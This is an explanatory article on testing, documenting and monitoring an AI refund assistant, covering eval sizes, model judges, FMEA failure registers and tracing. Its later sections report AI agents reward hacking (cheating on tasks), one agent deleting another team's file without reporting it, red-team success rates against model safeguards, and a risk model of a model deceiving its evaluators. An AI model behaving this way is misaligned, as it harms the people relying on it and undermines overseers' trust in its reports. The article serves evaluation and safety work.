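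The guide on tianpan.co sets minimums for both the observed score and the lower end of the interval. In its example, a summariser must score above 0.85 for factual consistency on 200 examples, with the lower end above 0.82. The refund team could similarly require an observed score of at least 95% and a lower end above 90%. A score of exactly 95% would then be enough with 300 cases but not with 100. The guide recommends 300 to 500 examples where failures are costly, and accepts 50 to 100 for low-stakes internal tools if the team acknowledges the greater uncertainty.

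### Severity, user groups and repeated runs

An overall score can improve while the failures get worse. Song gives an example, with invented numbers, of an agent that approves product reviews and is tested on 200 cases. A developer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer angry reviews to a person. Passes rise from 182 to 191, but the agent now publishes 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data. (Song gives the new pass rate as 93.5%, although the counts give 95.5%.) Song reports having met this pattern repeatedly in practice.

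Song requires a 100% pass rate for rules about safety and about when the agent must decline to answer, while quality rules might require 95%. If the grader cannot reach a verdict, the case counts as a failure under a safety rule and is excluded from the calculation under a quality rule. Even with no failures in 20 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, which is another reason to enforce the most important rules in code. The retailer's code can block a payment above $50, but it can't as easily stop the assistant from promising one, so the team still needs thousands of cases to test for promises.

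Separate pass marks for user groups prevent a similar problem. Suppose 30 of 300 test questions are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 260 of the 270 English ones right but only 25 of the Spanish ones. It scores 95% overall and 83% in Spanish. With so few Spanish cases, the interval for the Spanish score runs from 66% to 93%, so the team knows that Spanish customers probably get worse answers but not how much worse. A small group needs as many test cases as a large one for an equally precise estimate.

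Repeated runs show whether failures are concentrated in a few questions or spread across all of them. An assistant that always fails the same 5 questions out of 100 and one that fails every question one time in twenty both score 95% on a single run, on average. Song runs each case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run passes. With five runs, the first assistant still scores 95%, while the second falls to about 77% (0.95⁵). Developers can examine the five questions the first assistant fails to find what is missing, whereas the second might fail any customer. The repeats don't replace a larger eval set, because they don't add any new questions.

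### Comparing a version with the one before

It is easier to tell whether a new version is worse than the current one if both are run on the same questions, because only the questions where the verdict changed matter. McNemar's test, which Song recommends, calculates how often chance alone would split those changes at least as unevenly. Suppose the new version gets six fewer right out of 300. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If 14 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the net loss is the same, but the probability is about 29%.

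When a test is too small to find a difference between two versions, a team can mistake the result for evidence that there is none. *AgentAssay* (2026) avoids this by adding a third verdict to pass and fail. A new version fails if the drop in its pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set by the team. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough cases to detect a drop of that size. Any other result is inconclusive. With separate samples for the two versions, a team needs about 830 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 92%. The team also needs a fixed pass mark, because the current version may already be poor, as GPT-4o's sycophantic March version was.

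### The 90% similarity rule

*The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents*, a January 2026 post on Scrum.org, gives a ready-made criterion. The team collects 50 to 100 questions with approved answers written by people, and the agent's answers must be more than 90% semantically similar to the approved ones. The post suggests measuring this with ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that two texts share, or with cosine similarity, which compares embeddings (lists of numbers meant to represent a text's meaning).

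Even if no answer in such a set failed severely, the true rate of severe failures could be as high as 3% with 100 cases and almost 6% with 50. The post also doesn't specify whether 90% is the average across answers or the minimum for each one, and an average can stay above 90% when several answers are badly wrong.

A larger set would not fix the measure. Suppose the approved answer is "You can return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund", and the assistant gives the same sentence with 90 days. Thirteen of the 14 words match, so the answer scores 93% on the single-word version of ROUGE and passes. "Full refunds are available for 30 days after delivery if the item is unused" is correct but shares only six words with the approved answer, so it scores 43% and fails. On the version of ROUGE that counts pairs of words, the wrong answer would fail with 85%, but the correct one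 would score 8%.

Embeddings also handle numbers badly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with one answer that fits (a 20% stake) and one that doesn't (a 5% stake). On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In two widely used models, "2.5 seconds" was closer to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. Neither study tested return deadlines, but they give the retailer little reason to expect a similarity score to separate 30 days from 90.

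The problem extends beyond numbers. *MedMeta* (2026) used BERTScore, another embedding-based similarity measure, to grade conclusions drawn from medical studies. For one model, the average score was 0.855 with correct source material and 0.845 with deliberately negated material. For another, the score was slightly higher with the negated material.

A similarity score can still reveal a glaring fault, such as answers in the wrong language. The team can check deadlines and amounts by extracting the number from the answer and comparing it with the policy. Simple rules can't easily detect whether an answer omits an important condition, so many teams use a model judge, a language model that grades output against written criteria. Atlassian's model judges return only pass or fail, and its team compares the results with a person's before trusting them.

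### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a release gate for four weeks at a company developing a marketing assistant. The assistant had eight specialised agents and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each code change merged into the main version triggered a set of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study. The gate used five measures.

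| Measure | Threshold | What it counts | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | Tests with no detected issue | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | At least 90% | Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | Always 100% |
| Response time | Under 15 seconds | The time within which 95% of answers arrive | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety | At least 95% | Safety tests passed | 96–100% |
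| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | Answers requiring retrieval that show a source | 50–100% |

The gate releases a version if it meets all five thresholds and rejects it if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, which is 56% for evidence coverage. It holds any other version for a person to examine. The 38 runs covered more than 20 internal releases and resulted in 36 approvals, two rejections and no holds. The rejected builds were the first two, and both had a task success rate of 100%, but only half of the answers that needed a source showed one.

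Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have approved both rejected builds, while removing the safety measure changed no decisions. This is a good argument for measuring sources separately from task success, but it doesn't show that the gate was right. The two builds counted as severe failures because their evidence coverage was low, and nobody confirmed that judgment independently of the gate. The measure also checks only that an answer shows a source, not that the source supports it. An assistant that cited the returns policy for its 90-day deadline would pass whether or not the policy supported that deadline.

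The thresholds came largely from the system's baseline. Task success was about 92% to 95% before the study, and Maiorano set the threshold at 80% to leave room for variation. Unsurprisingly, no run came close to failing. A threshold set this way can detect a collapse in performance, but it doesn't establish that 80% is good enough for users. Two of the approved runs had only 13 tests, and even a perfect score on 13 tests gives a Wilson interval that starts at 77%, below the threshold.

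Teams that copy the gate should change some details. A build could fail almost a third of its safety tests and still be held rather than rejected, because 70% of the safety threshold is 66.5%. The published pseudocode also treats higher values as better for every measure, so if implemented as written, it would reject a build for answering in less than 10.5 seconds.

Maiorano also took 60 test cases, 20 that the gate's checks had failed and 40 that they had passed, and had two people and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge and the gate agreed on 38 cases, or 63.3%. Two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

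κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The gate accepted 40 of the 60 cases and the judge accepted 44, so they would agree 57.8% of the time by chance. This gives κ = (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The figure is low partly because the judge saw only the text, while the gate rejected 16 answers for being slow and four for internal errors, such as using the wrong agent. The judge accepted 13 of those 20. It also rejected nine answers that the gate had accepted, some of them because they invented product features or broke off. A team that used only one of the two would therefore miss some faults. The human raters were not a firm standard either, since they agreed with each other on 83.3% of cases, with a κ of only 0.36.

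In a companion study, *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tested whether a gate would stop deliberately damaged versions of a system. The harness combines several measures into a weighted score, but a policy violation blocks a release whatever the score. He removed safety rules from the prompt of a system that sorts support tickets and ran it on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. The share of responses that followed the policy fell from 97% and 93% to zero, and the gate rejected both versions. Sorting accuracy rose slightly in both, so a gate based only on accuracy would have let them through.

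The undamaged system was already poor, sending 28% of tickets to the right place in one dataset and 38% in the other. A simple word-based classifier managed 50% and 88% in a larger sample. The gate compared damaged versions with the undamaged system, so it could only detect that they had become worse. The study included no human check of the results.

### How reliable model judges are

Model judges do well when the criterion is clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether responses broke specific rules. Agreement between the judge and the people (κ = 0.71) was close to agreement among the people (κ = 0.76). *InsightPro* (2026) used the recent model GPT-6 Astra to score 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Weaker judges agreed less with the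 experts.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with a candidate answer to judge and the verified answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, whether or not the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning. The retailer can supply approved answers for its eval set but not for new questions from customers, so it should expect the same judge to be less accurate after release. The 96.5% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it.

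Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistake. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with a short prompt, but 52% with a long, detailed one. Suppose a judge is wrong about 350 of the refund assistant's 10,000 daily answers, accepting 280 wrong answers and rejecting 70 right ones. The measured pass rate would be 97.1% instead of 95%, and the judge would miss more than half of the 500 wrong answers. Changing the judge, or only its prompt, may therefore change the score even when the assistant has stayed the same.

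Model judges are less dependable when the criterion leaves more room for opinion. On the 47 items that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classed as ambiguous, two judges that used different models but were otherwise identical disagreed 36.5% of the time. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared model judges with medical specialists. The judges generally picked the same best tool as the specialists, but ranked the others differently and reported larger differences between the tools.

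Using several judges doesn't always help. Averaging can cancel out errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests on how positive or toxic a sentence was, averaging three models' ratings reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. In the clinical study, the combined judges' rankings had an average correlation of −0.07 with the specialists' rankings, compared with 0.47 for the best single judge.

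How well a judge agrees with people also depends on who those people are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with the ratings that experts and paid online workers had given the same 1,600 summaries. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the workers. The workers agreed well among themselves, and the experts predicted the workers' ratings no better than the judge did. The two groups had followed different procedures, so expertise may not be the only cause of the difference. For the retailer, employees who know the refund policy might grade an answer quite differently from customers who mainly notice its tone. If the criterion concerns correctness, the retailer should compare the judge with the employees.

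A model judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language research that found that fewer than 8% of studies using a model judge explicitly checked its judgments against people's.

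The retailer could run this check by having employees grade 300 of the assistant's answers. But if 5% are wrong, the sample will contain only about 15 wrong answers. A judge that caught 14 of them would have a detection rate of 93%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 99%. To measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers, the team should add a few hundred answers they know are wrong, taken from past failures or written for the purpose, and report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

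## What should be written down about how the feature fails?

A failure mode is a specific way a feature can go wrong, with its cause and effect. For example, "the assistant quotes a returns deadline that the retailer has since shortened" is specific enough, while "the assistant sometimes makes mistakes" is too vague. Teams keep failure modes in a failure register, which also records how bad each failure is, how often it happens, how anyone would notice it and who deals with it. The eval set depends on this register because it can only measure failures that someone thought to include.

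### Where the list comes from

Other people's incidents are the easiest source of entries for the failure register. A retailer that had read about Cursor's support bot or Air Canada's chatbot would already have listed "invents a policy". For assistants that can also act, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 6.6% as involving unauthorised access. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 40.7% as having done no real damage.

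These reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs went well in the same period. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore uses incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The retailer can likewise treat an incident elsewhere as a reason to add a failure mode, but it has to measure the rate in its own tests.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail before its users do. A tester might claim that an employee has already approved a refund, or paste in a fake policy. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from a red-teaming competition in November 2026. Participants got past the safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and those of the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL,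 in 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, a patient attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts, if the attempts were independent. The register should therefore state whether a rate applies to each message or to each determined attacker.

Published classifications help a team find gaps in its list. Pan and colleagues divide AI failures into four levels. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

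| Level | What fails | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, the data, the retrieval of documents or the servers | It finds the right policy passage but misstates the deadline |
| Operational loop | The sequence of steps, checks and stopping rules | It repeats a failed order lookup instead of passing the case to an employee |
| Agentic conduct | Limits on what the agent may do | It reads another customer's order |
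| Network and governance | Cooperation between agents, or the organisation's oversight | A second AI agent checks the answers but makes the same mistakes because it uses the same model |

One failure can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked, so a team that examines the parts separately could easily miss the problem.

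*Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) suggests asking the people who will use or pay for the system what kinds of failure can occur, how often and why, what each kind costs, and who would accept it at what rate. The answers may differ within a company. The retailer's finance department might tolerate a refused refund more readily than a mistaken payment, while the support team might prefer the mistaken payment.

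### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since 1949 to find and rank possible failures early enough to prevent them. It began in the US military, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. The American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook in 2019, whose seven steps Quality Digest (2020) explains with the example of a drill press. For the refund assistant they might look like this:

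1. **Planning.** The team decides what to cover, here answers about refunds and payments of up to $50.
2. **Structure.** It divides the process into steps: receive the question, find the policy passage, write the answer, then pay or pass the case on.
3. **Function.** It writes down what each step should achieve, such as "find the current passage on return deadlines".
4. **Failure.** It turns each function into its opposite. "Finds an outdated passage" is the failure mode. Asking why leads to the cause (the search index still contains the old policy page), and asking what happens next leads to the effect (a customer relies on the wrong deadline).
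5. **Risk.** It lists the existing safeguards and rates the failure.
6. **Improvement.** It changes the process and rates the failure again.
7. **Documentation.** It records the result and passes on what it learned to teams with similar products.

The traditional rating multiplies three numbers from 1 to 10:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A detection rating of 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The formula is flawed because it can give very different failures the same score. Suppose the refund assistant rarely shows a customer a stranger's address, and the team rates this 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection. It also often gives long-winded answers, which the team rates 3, 8 and 6. Both score 144, though the first failure is much more serious. The ratings are only ranks, so nothing justifies treating a severity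 of 9 as three times a severity of 3, or letting high frequency offset low severity.

The 2019 handbook replaces multiplication with Action Priority, a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, added the method to its own FMEA standard. If the rating is High, the team must either act or justify in writing why its safeguards are sufficient. If the rating is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, action is optional. The table below uses the full lookup table in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software vendor Relyence.

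| Severity, occurrence, detection | Multiplied score | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 8 | 144 | High |
| 3, 8, 6 | 144 | Medium |
| 10, 4, 3 | 120 | High |
| 3, 7, 6 | 126 | Low |

The last two rows show a risk of acting only on scores above a fixed number. The usual cut-off is 125, according to *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, a hospital study that used both methods. With that cut-off, a team would have to deal with the minor failure that scores 126 and could ignore the potentially catastrophic one that scores 120.

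*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 63 ways radiation treatment can go wrong. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated each one. Action Priority selected 7 for attention. The traditional method, which flagged the top quarter of scores and everything with a severity of at least 8, selected the same 7 and 23 others. It also took more than twice as long.

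The shorter list depended on combining the nine sets of ratings by taking the lowest occurrence, the highest severity and the average detection rating. With the highest rating for all three, Action Priority selected 38 failures and the traditional method 30. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 combinations of ratings, acting on everything rated High or Medium required about as many actions as a cut-off score of 100, which also suggests that teams shouldn't expect less work. The better reason to switch to Action Priority is that it gives severity more weight. Neither study checked whether the selected failures were the ones that later caused harm.

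The physicists found it hardest to agree on detection ratings, even after discussion. The handbook helps somewhat by linking ratings to the type of safeguard. Inspection by people can't be rated better than 6 for detection, and a safeguard that relies on people following instructions can't be rated better than 2 for occurrence. A prompt that tells the model never to promise more than $50 resembles such an instruction, whereas code that blocks the payment is more like a machine part that cannot fit the wrong way round.

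FMEA's three ratings also leave out how many people a failure affects before anyone stops it, which Rangel and colleagues suggest adding as a fourth factor. This factor is even more important for an AI feature than for a drill press. One outdated page can affect everyone who asks the assistant about it, while an employee who remembers an old deadline misinforms only the customers they serve.

A small team may find ten-point scales excessive. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four severity levels, each with a required response. Catastrophic failures stop automated processing, and critical ones need human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff check marginal failures by sampling, and software handles negligible ones. With these levels, the retailer doesn't have to decide whether a wrong deadline is a 6 or a 7, but it still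 has to decide whether an employee must see the answer before the customer does.

### A complete entry

Suppose the retailer has shortened its returns period from 90 days to 30. It tests the assistant on 300 questions about rules that changed in the past year, which make up a tenth of all questions. All figures in this entry are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant quotes an outdated returns deadline, 90 days instead of 30 |
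| Trigger | A customer asks about a rule that changed in the past year |
| Cause | The search index still contains the old policy page |
| Effect | The customer returns an item after day 30, and the retailer either refuses the refund or pays one it does not owe |
| Severity | 7 out of 10 |
| Measured rate | 12 of 300 test questions, or 4% (95% interval 2.3–6.9%); about 40 answers a day |
| Detection | Employees check 200 random answers a day; rating 8 |
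| Response | Remove the old page; block any answer whose source is not the current version and pass the case to an employee; honour the 90 days for customers who were promised them |
| Owner | The product manager for customer support |
| Decision | Blocks release |
| Retest | After any change to the policy, search index, prompt or model |

The severity rating follows Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, which assigns 7 and 8 only to failures that leave customers highly dissatisfied. The occurrence rating uses the older scale in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, where a failure rate of 1 in 20 is rated 7, and 1 in 25 is close to that. The detection rating is poor because a random sample of 200 answers would contain, on average, only 0.8 with this fault. Ratings of 7, 7 and 8 make the Action Priority High.

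The release is blocked because the retailer's limit on false promises is fewer than one in a thousand answers, and this failure alone accounts for four in a thousand. The fix lowers the occurrence rating, perhaps to 3, and an automatic check on the source might be rated 2 for detection, which would make the priority Low. If the retailer relied on employees to notice outdated answers, the detection rating could not be better than 6, and the priority would remain Medium.

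The team still has to show that the fix works. If it repeats the test with 300 new questions and finds no outdated answers, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or about 10 answers a day. That would use up the whole allowance for false promises. With 600 questions and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 5 a day, which leaves some of the allowance for other kinds of false promise.

Other entries can be marked "tolerated". For example, the retailer might accept the assistant passing an easy question to an employee in up to 5% of cases. The entry needs to include this limit as well as the decision, so that the team has to reconsider if the share rises to 15%.

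### Limits inherited from the model

Some of the refund assistant's failure modes come from the model it uses. One is reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the task properly. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, in the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

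*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Faisal also reports wide uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but small differences between models may be due to chance.

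The retailer can't estimate its own failures by multiplying these rates by 10,000 answers, because its assistant does different tasks and has different opportunities to cheat. Results also vary between benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts such as skipping verification steps, and the lowest cheating rate was 0%. The retailer should restate the general warning as a specific failure its own assistant could have, such as issuing a refund without looking up the order and telling the customer that it had checked.

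The register entry would name the model version, cite Gray Swan's figure as the reason for concern, and list the retailer's own rate as "not measured" until the retailer has run a test. Testers can use the lookup log to verify each claim that an order was checked. Code can also block payment unless the log contains a successful lookup for that order, which prevents the most expensive version of the failure whichever model is used.

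If the retailer switches models, it should reopen the entry, even if the new model comes from the same company. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A model that cheats less may also do worse on other measures. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents.

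The retailer cannot measure some inherited risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to a model that has learned to deceive the people who evaluate it. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. A test of 300 refund questions could not confirm or refute these ratings. The retailer can still record the risk with the provider's evidence and limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can do.

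### What different readers need

The register is for the team, which needs causes, test results and names. Much of it should stay internal, at least until the team fixes the faults. For example, an entry explaining which false story gets a refund approved would help fraudsters.

Operators and business customers need to know what the system is for, where its developers tested it and when someone should step in. Maalej and colleagues describe Google's trial of a highly accurate system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai hospitals, where about 20% of the images did not meet the quality its developers had assumed. A document that reported only the accuracy on good images would have been of little use to the nurses, who needed to know which images the system couldn't judge and what to do with those patients. For the retailer's support staff, the instructions might list the languages the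 team has tested and explain how to suspend refunds after a policy change.

Customers need much less detail. A limitation such as "I can't see purchases made in our shops" should appear in the chat window before they ask a question. If it appears only on a page about the company's use of AI, a customer may waste ten minutes asking about a shop purchase. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help customers decide which ones to check.

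*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) strongly influenced the documents written for operators and business customers. It proposed that developers publish a model card of one or two pages with each trained model, listing the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it and its results for different groups of people. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates by age and gender.

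System cards extend this to the product around the model, including its filters and tools, and usually report the results of adversarial tests. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. They have since become much longer. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has about 120 pages. The retailer's support staff won't read a document like that, so its team should go through the relevant card once and copy the few limitations that matter for refunds into its register.

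Many developers don't document how their systems fail, which is what the retailer most needs to know. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most had a section on training, but fewer than a fifth had one on limitations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. Only four had a system card of their own, and the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had also added new companies and changed its criteria, so the drop is not all due to companies disclosing less.

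These studies mainly measure completeness, and a complete card can still be wrong. Independent tests such as Gray Swan's help check providers' own accounts, although Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Whether anyone reads the list

Critics say that people ignore lists of limitations and that companies publish them mainly to protect themselves. These objections have some merit. Most Claude Code users kept the lowered reasoning setting despite Anthropic's notices. If a retailer knows its assistant quotes old deadlines and only adds a warning, the customer still has to deal with the fault.

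The legal protection may also be weaker than companies hope. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer even though the correct rule was on another page of the airline's website. The objection is therefore strongest when a company discloses a failure instead of fixing it. It is weaker against an internal register, because an entry can stop a release even if no customer reads it.

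For that to happen, the entry must be testable. The team can't check a statement like "The assistant may occasionally provide outdated information", because it would be true whether the assistant made one such error a year or 500 a day. The entry about return deadlines has a reproducible trigger, a count, a limit and a person who must respond, so a colleague who had never seen the assistant could repeat the test and reach the same decision.

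The detection field needs its own test, because teams can easily overrate their safeguards. Boston and colleagues planted errors in documents and had an early-stage AI auditing system process them in 220 runs. The results for these documents looked no different from those for clean documents, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the planted errors. The system sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, but this large reduction in human work was not evidence that it had found the errors that mattered.

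The retailer could put the old returns page back into a test copy of its search index, ask about the deadline 50 times, and count how many wrong answers the automatic check blocks. It could then base the detection score on that count instead of arguing over whether it should be a 2 or an 8. Pan and colleagues point out that such evidence may no longer hold after a change to a prompt, policy, model or tool, so the entry should also give the date and version of the test.

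## What must be monitored, and when should the feature be withdrawn?

The refund assistant's test results and failure register describe how it behaved before release. After release, the retailer may change its returns policy, customers may ask about new products, and the supplier may change the model. The team therefore has to keep checking the assistant's answers and decide in advance which results would lead them to withdraw it.

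Most companies monitor their websites by uptime (the share of time the service responds), latency (how long it takes to respond) and error codes (automatic notices that a request failed). These measures don't show whether an answer is right. Imoh explains in *What Is AI Observability?* (2026) that an AI feature can give wrong answers while every service behind it returns a success code. Some faults even improve these measures. A model that reasons less usually answers sooner, so Anthropic's change to Claude Code in March 2026 could have looked like an improvement on a chart of response times.

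### One refund answer, step by step

Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what a running system did and why. For an AI feature, the main record is the trace, which links every step behind one answer. Engineers call the record of a single step a span.

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived five weeks ago, can I still send it back?" The assistant says yes, within 90 days, but the retailer has shortened the period to 30 days. A useful trace would contain the following illustrative details.

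| Step | What to record | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Time, conversation ID, language, release number | 14:02, English, release 41 |
| Order lookup | Tool, input, result, any error | Kettle delivered 35 days ago |
| Document search | Search text; ID, version and relevance score of each passage | Returns page, March version, 0.91; June version, 0.88 |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, settings, prompt version | Prompt version 17, no error |
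| Rule checks | Version and result of each rule | No payment proposed, all passed |
| Answer | Text or a reference to it, source shown, any payment | "90 days", with a link to the March version |
| Follow-up | Grade, correction or complaint | Complaint after the retailer refused the return |

The fault lies in the document search. It scored the old page slightly higher than the new one, and the model correctly repeated the old page's deadline. Without the document versions, the team might have blamed the model and replaced it, but the new model would have read the old page too. If the search had returned only the June version, the model or the prompt would be the likely cause.

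The release number identifies one combination of model, prompt, search index, tools and rules, so the team can use it to find other answers from the same combination. The team can also search the traces for the March page and list every customer who may have received the old deadline.

However, a trace covers only the steps that developers have set up for recording, and it doesn't reveal the model's private reasoning, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. It also shows little about faults on the supplier's servers. During Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, for example, customers' traces would presumably have shown the usual model name.

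### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Many companies sell tools for storing and searching traces, and the tools work together more easily if everyone uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains such names for software in general and is developing a set for generative AI. Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) reports that the project still labelled the whole set "Development" as of 4 December 2026, which means that names can change. The project moved the set to a separate repository in June, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August.

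Changes have been frequent. The software vendor Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Later versions added a span for document searches and a standard way to record eval results, although another tool or a person has to do the grading. A chart that relies on an old name may stop receiving data after an update. Holloran advises teams to stay on a fixed version of the recording software.

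OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers much of the kettle trace. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to "gpt-4-0613". It specifies at least an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document. But its fields for a model call don't include a prompt version, and it doesn't specify document versions, so the retailer would have to add both. Without document versions, the trace might show that the search found a returns page but not which version.

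Standard names don't guarantee comparable numbers either. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text reused from an earlier request, while Anthropic's leaves it out. If a team copies both counts unchanged, Anthropic's model can look almost free next to OpenAI's for the same work. Response times can also be too low if the software retries a failed request and the span covers only the successful attempt.

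Setting all this up takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether AI agents can do much of the work under engineers' review. Suppliers have started to help. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a public beta that exports traces from its Claude platform to customers' own tools, as Smith reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). The retailer would still need to record the steps that run on its own computers, such as the $50 check.

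### Logging and privacy

The text of a conversation is often both the most useful and the most sensitive part of a trace. Customers type their names and addresses, and sometimes explain that they are returning something because of an illness or a death. OpenTelemetry's specification therefore leaves prompts and answers out by default. Teams can choose to include them in the trace, which suits testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, the specification recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

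Deleting the text quickly protects customers but also removes evidence. Suppose the retailer deletes conversations after 30 days. A customer who was promised 90 days may try to return the kettle on day 80, when nobody can check what the assistant wrote. The retailer could keep the full text for 30 days and a few facts from it for longer, such as the document version and the deadline quoted.

Those facts are less sensitive but not anonymous. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even when an ID number reveals nothing. The smaller record therefore also needs access limits and a deletion date. A button that lets customers share a conversation when they complain would give staff some of the cases they most need to read, and might avoid the delays that privacy rules caused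 Anthropic in 2025.

### Signals of quality

A trace helps to explain a wrong answer once someone has found it. Employees can find wrong answers most directly by grading a random sample against the current policy. At 200 answers a day, the sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but misses rare faults. Grading can also be slow or impossible. If a customer says a parcel arrived broken, an employee may not know for days whether the assistant was right to offer a refund.

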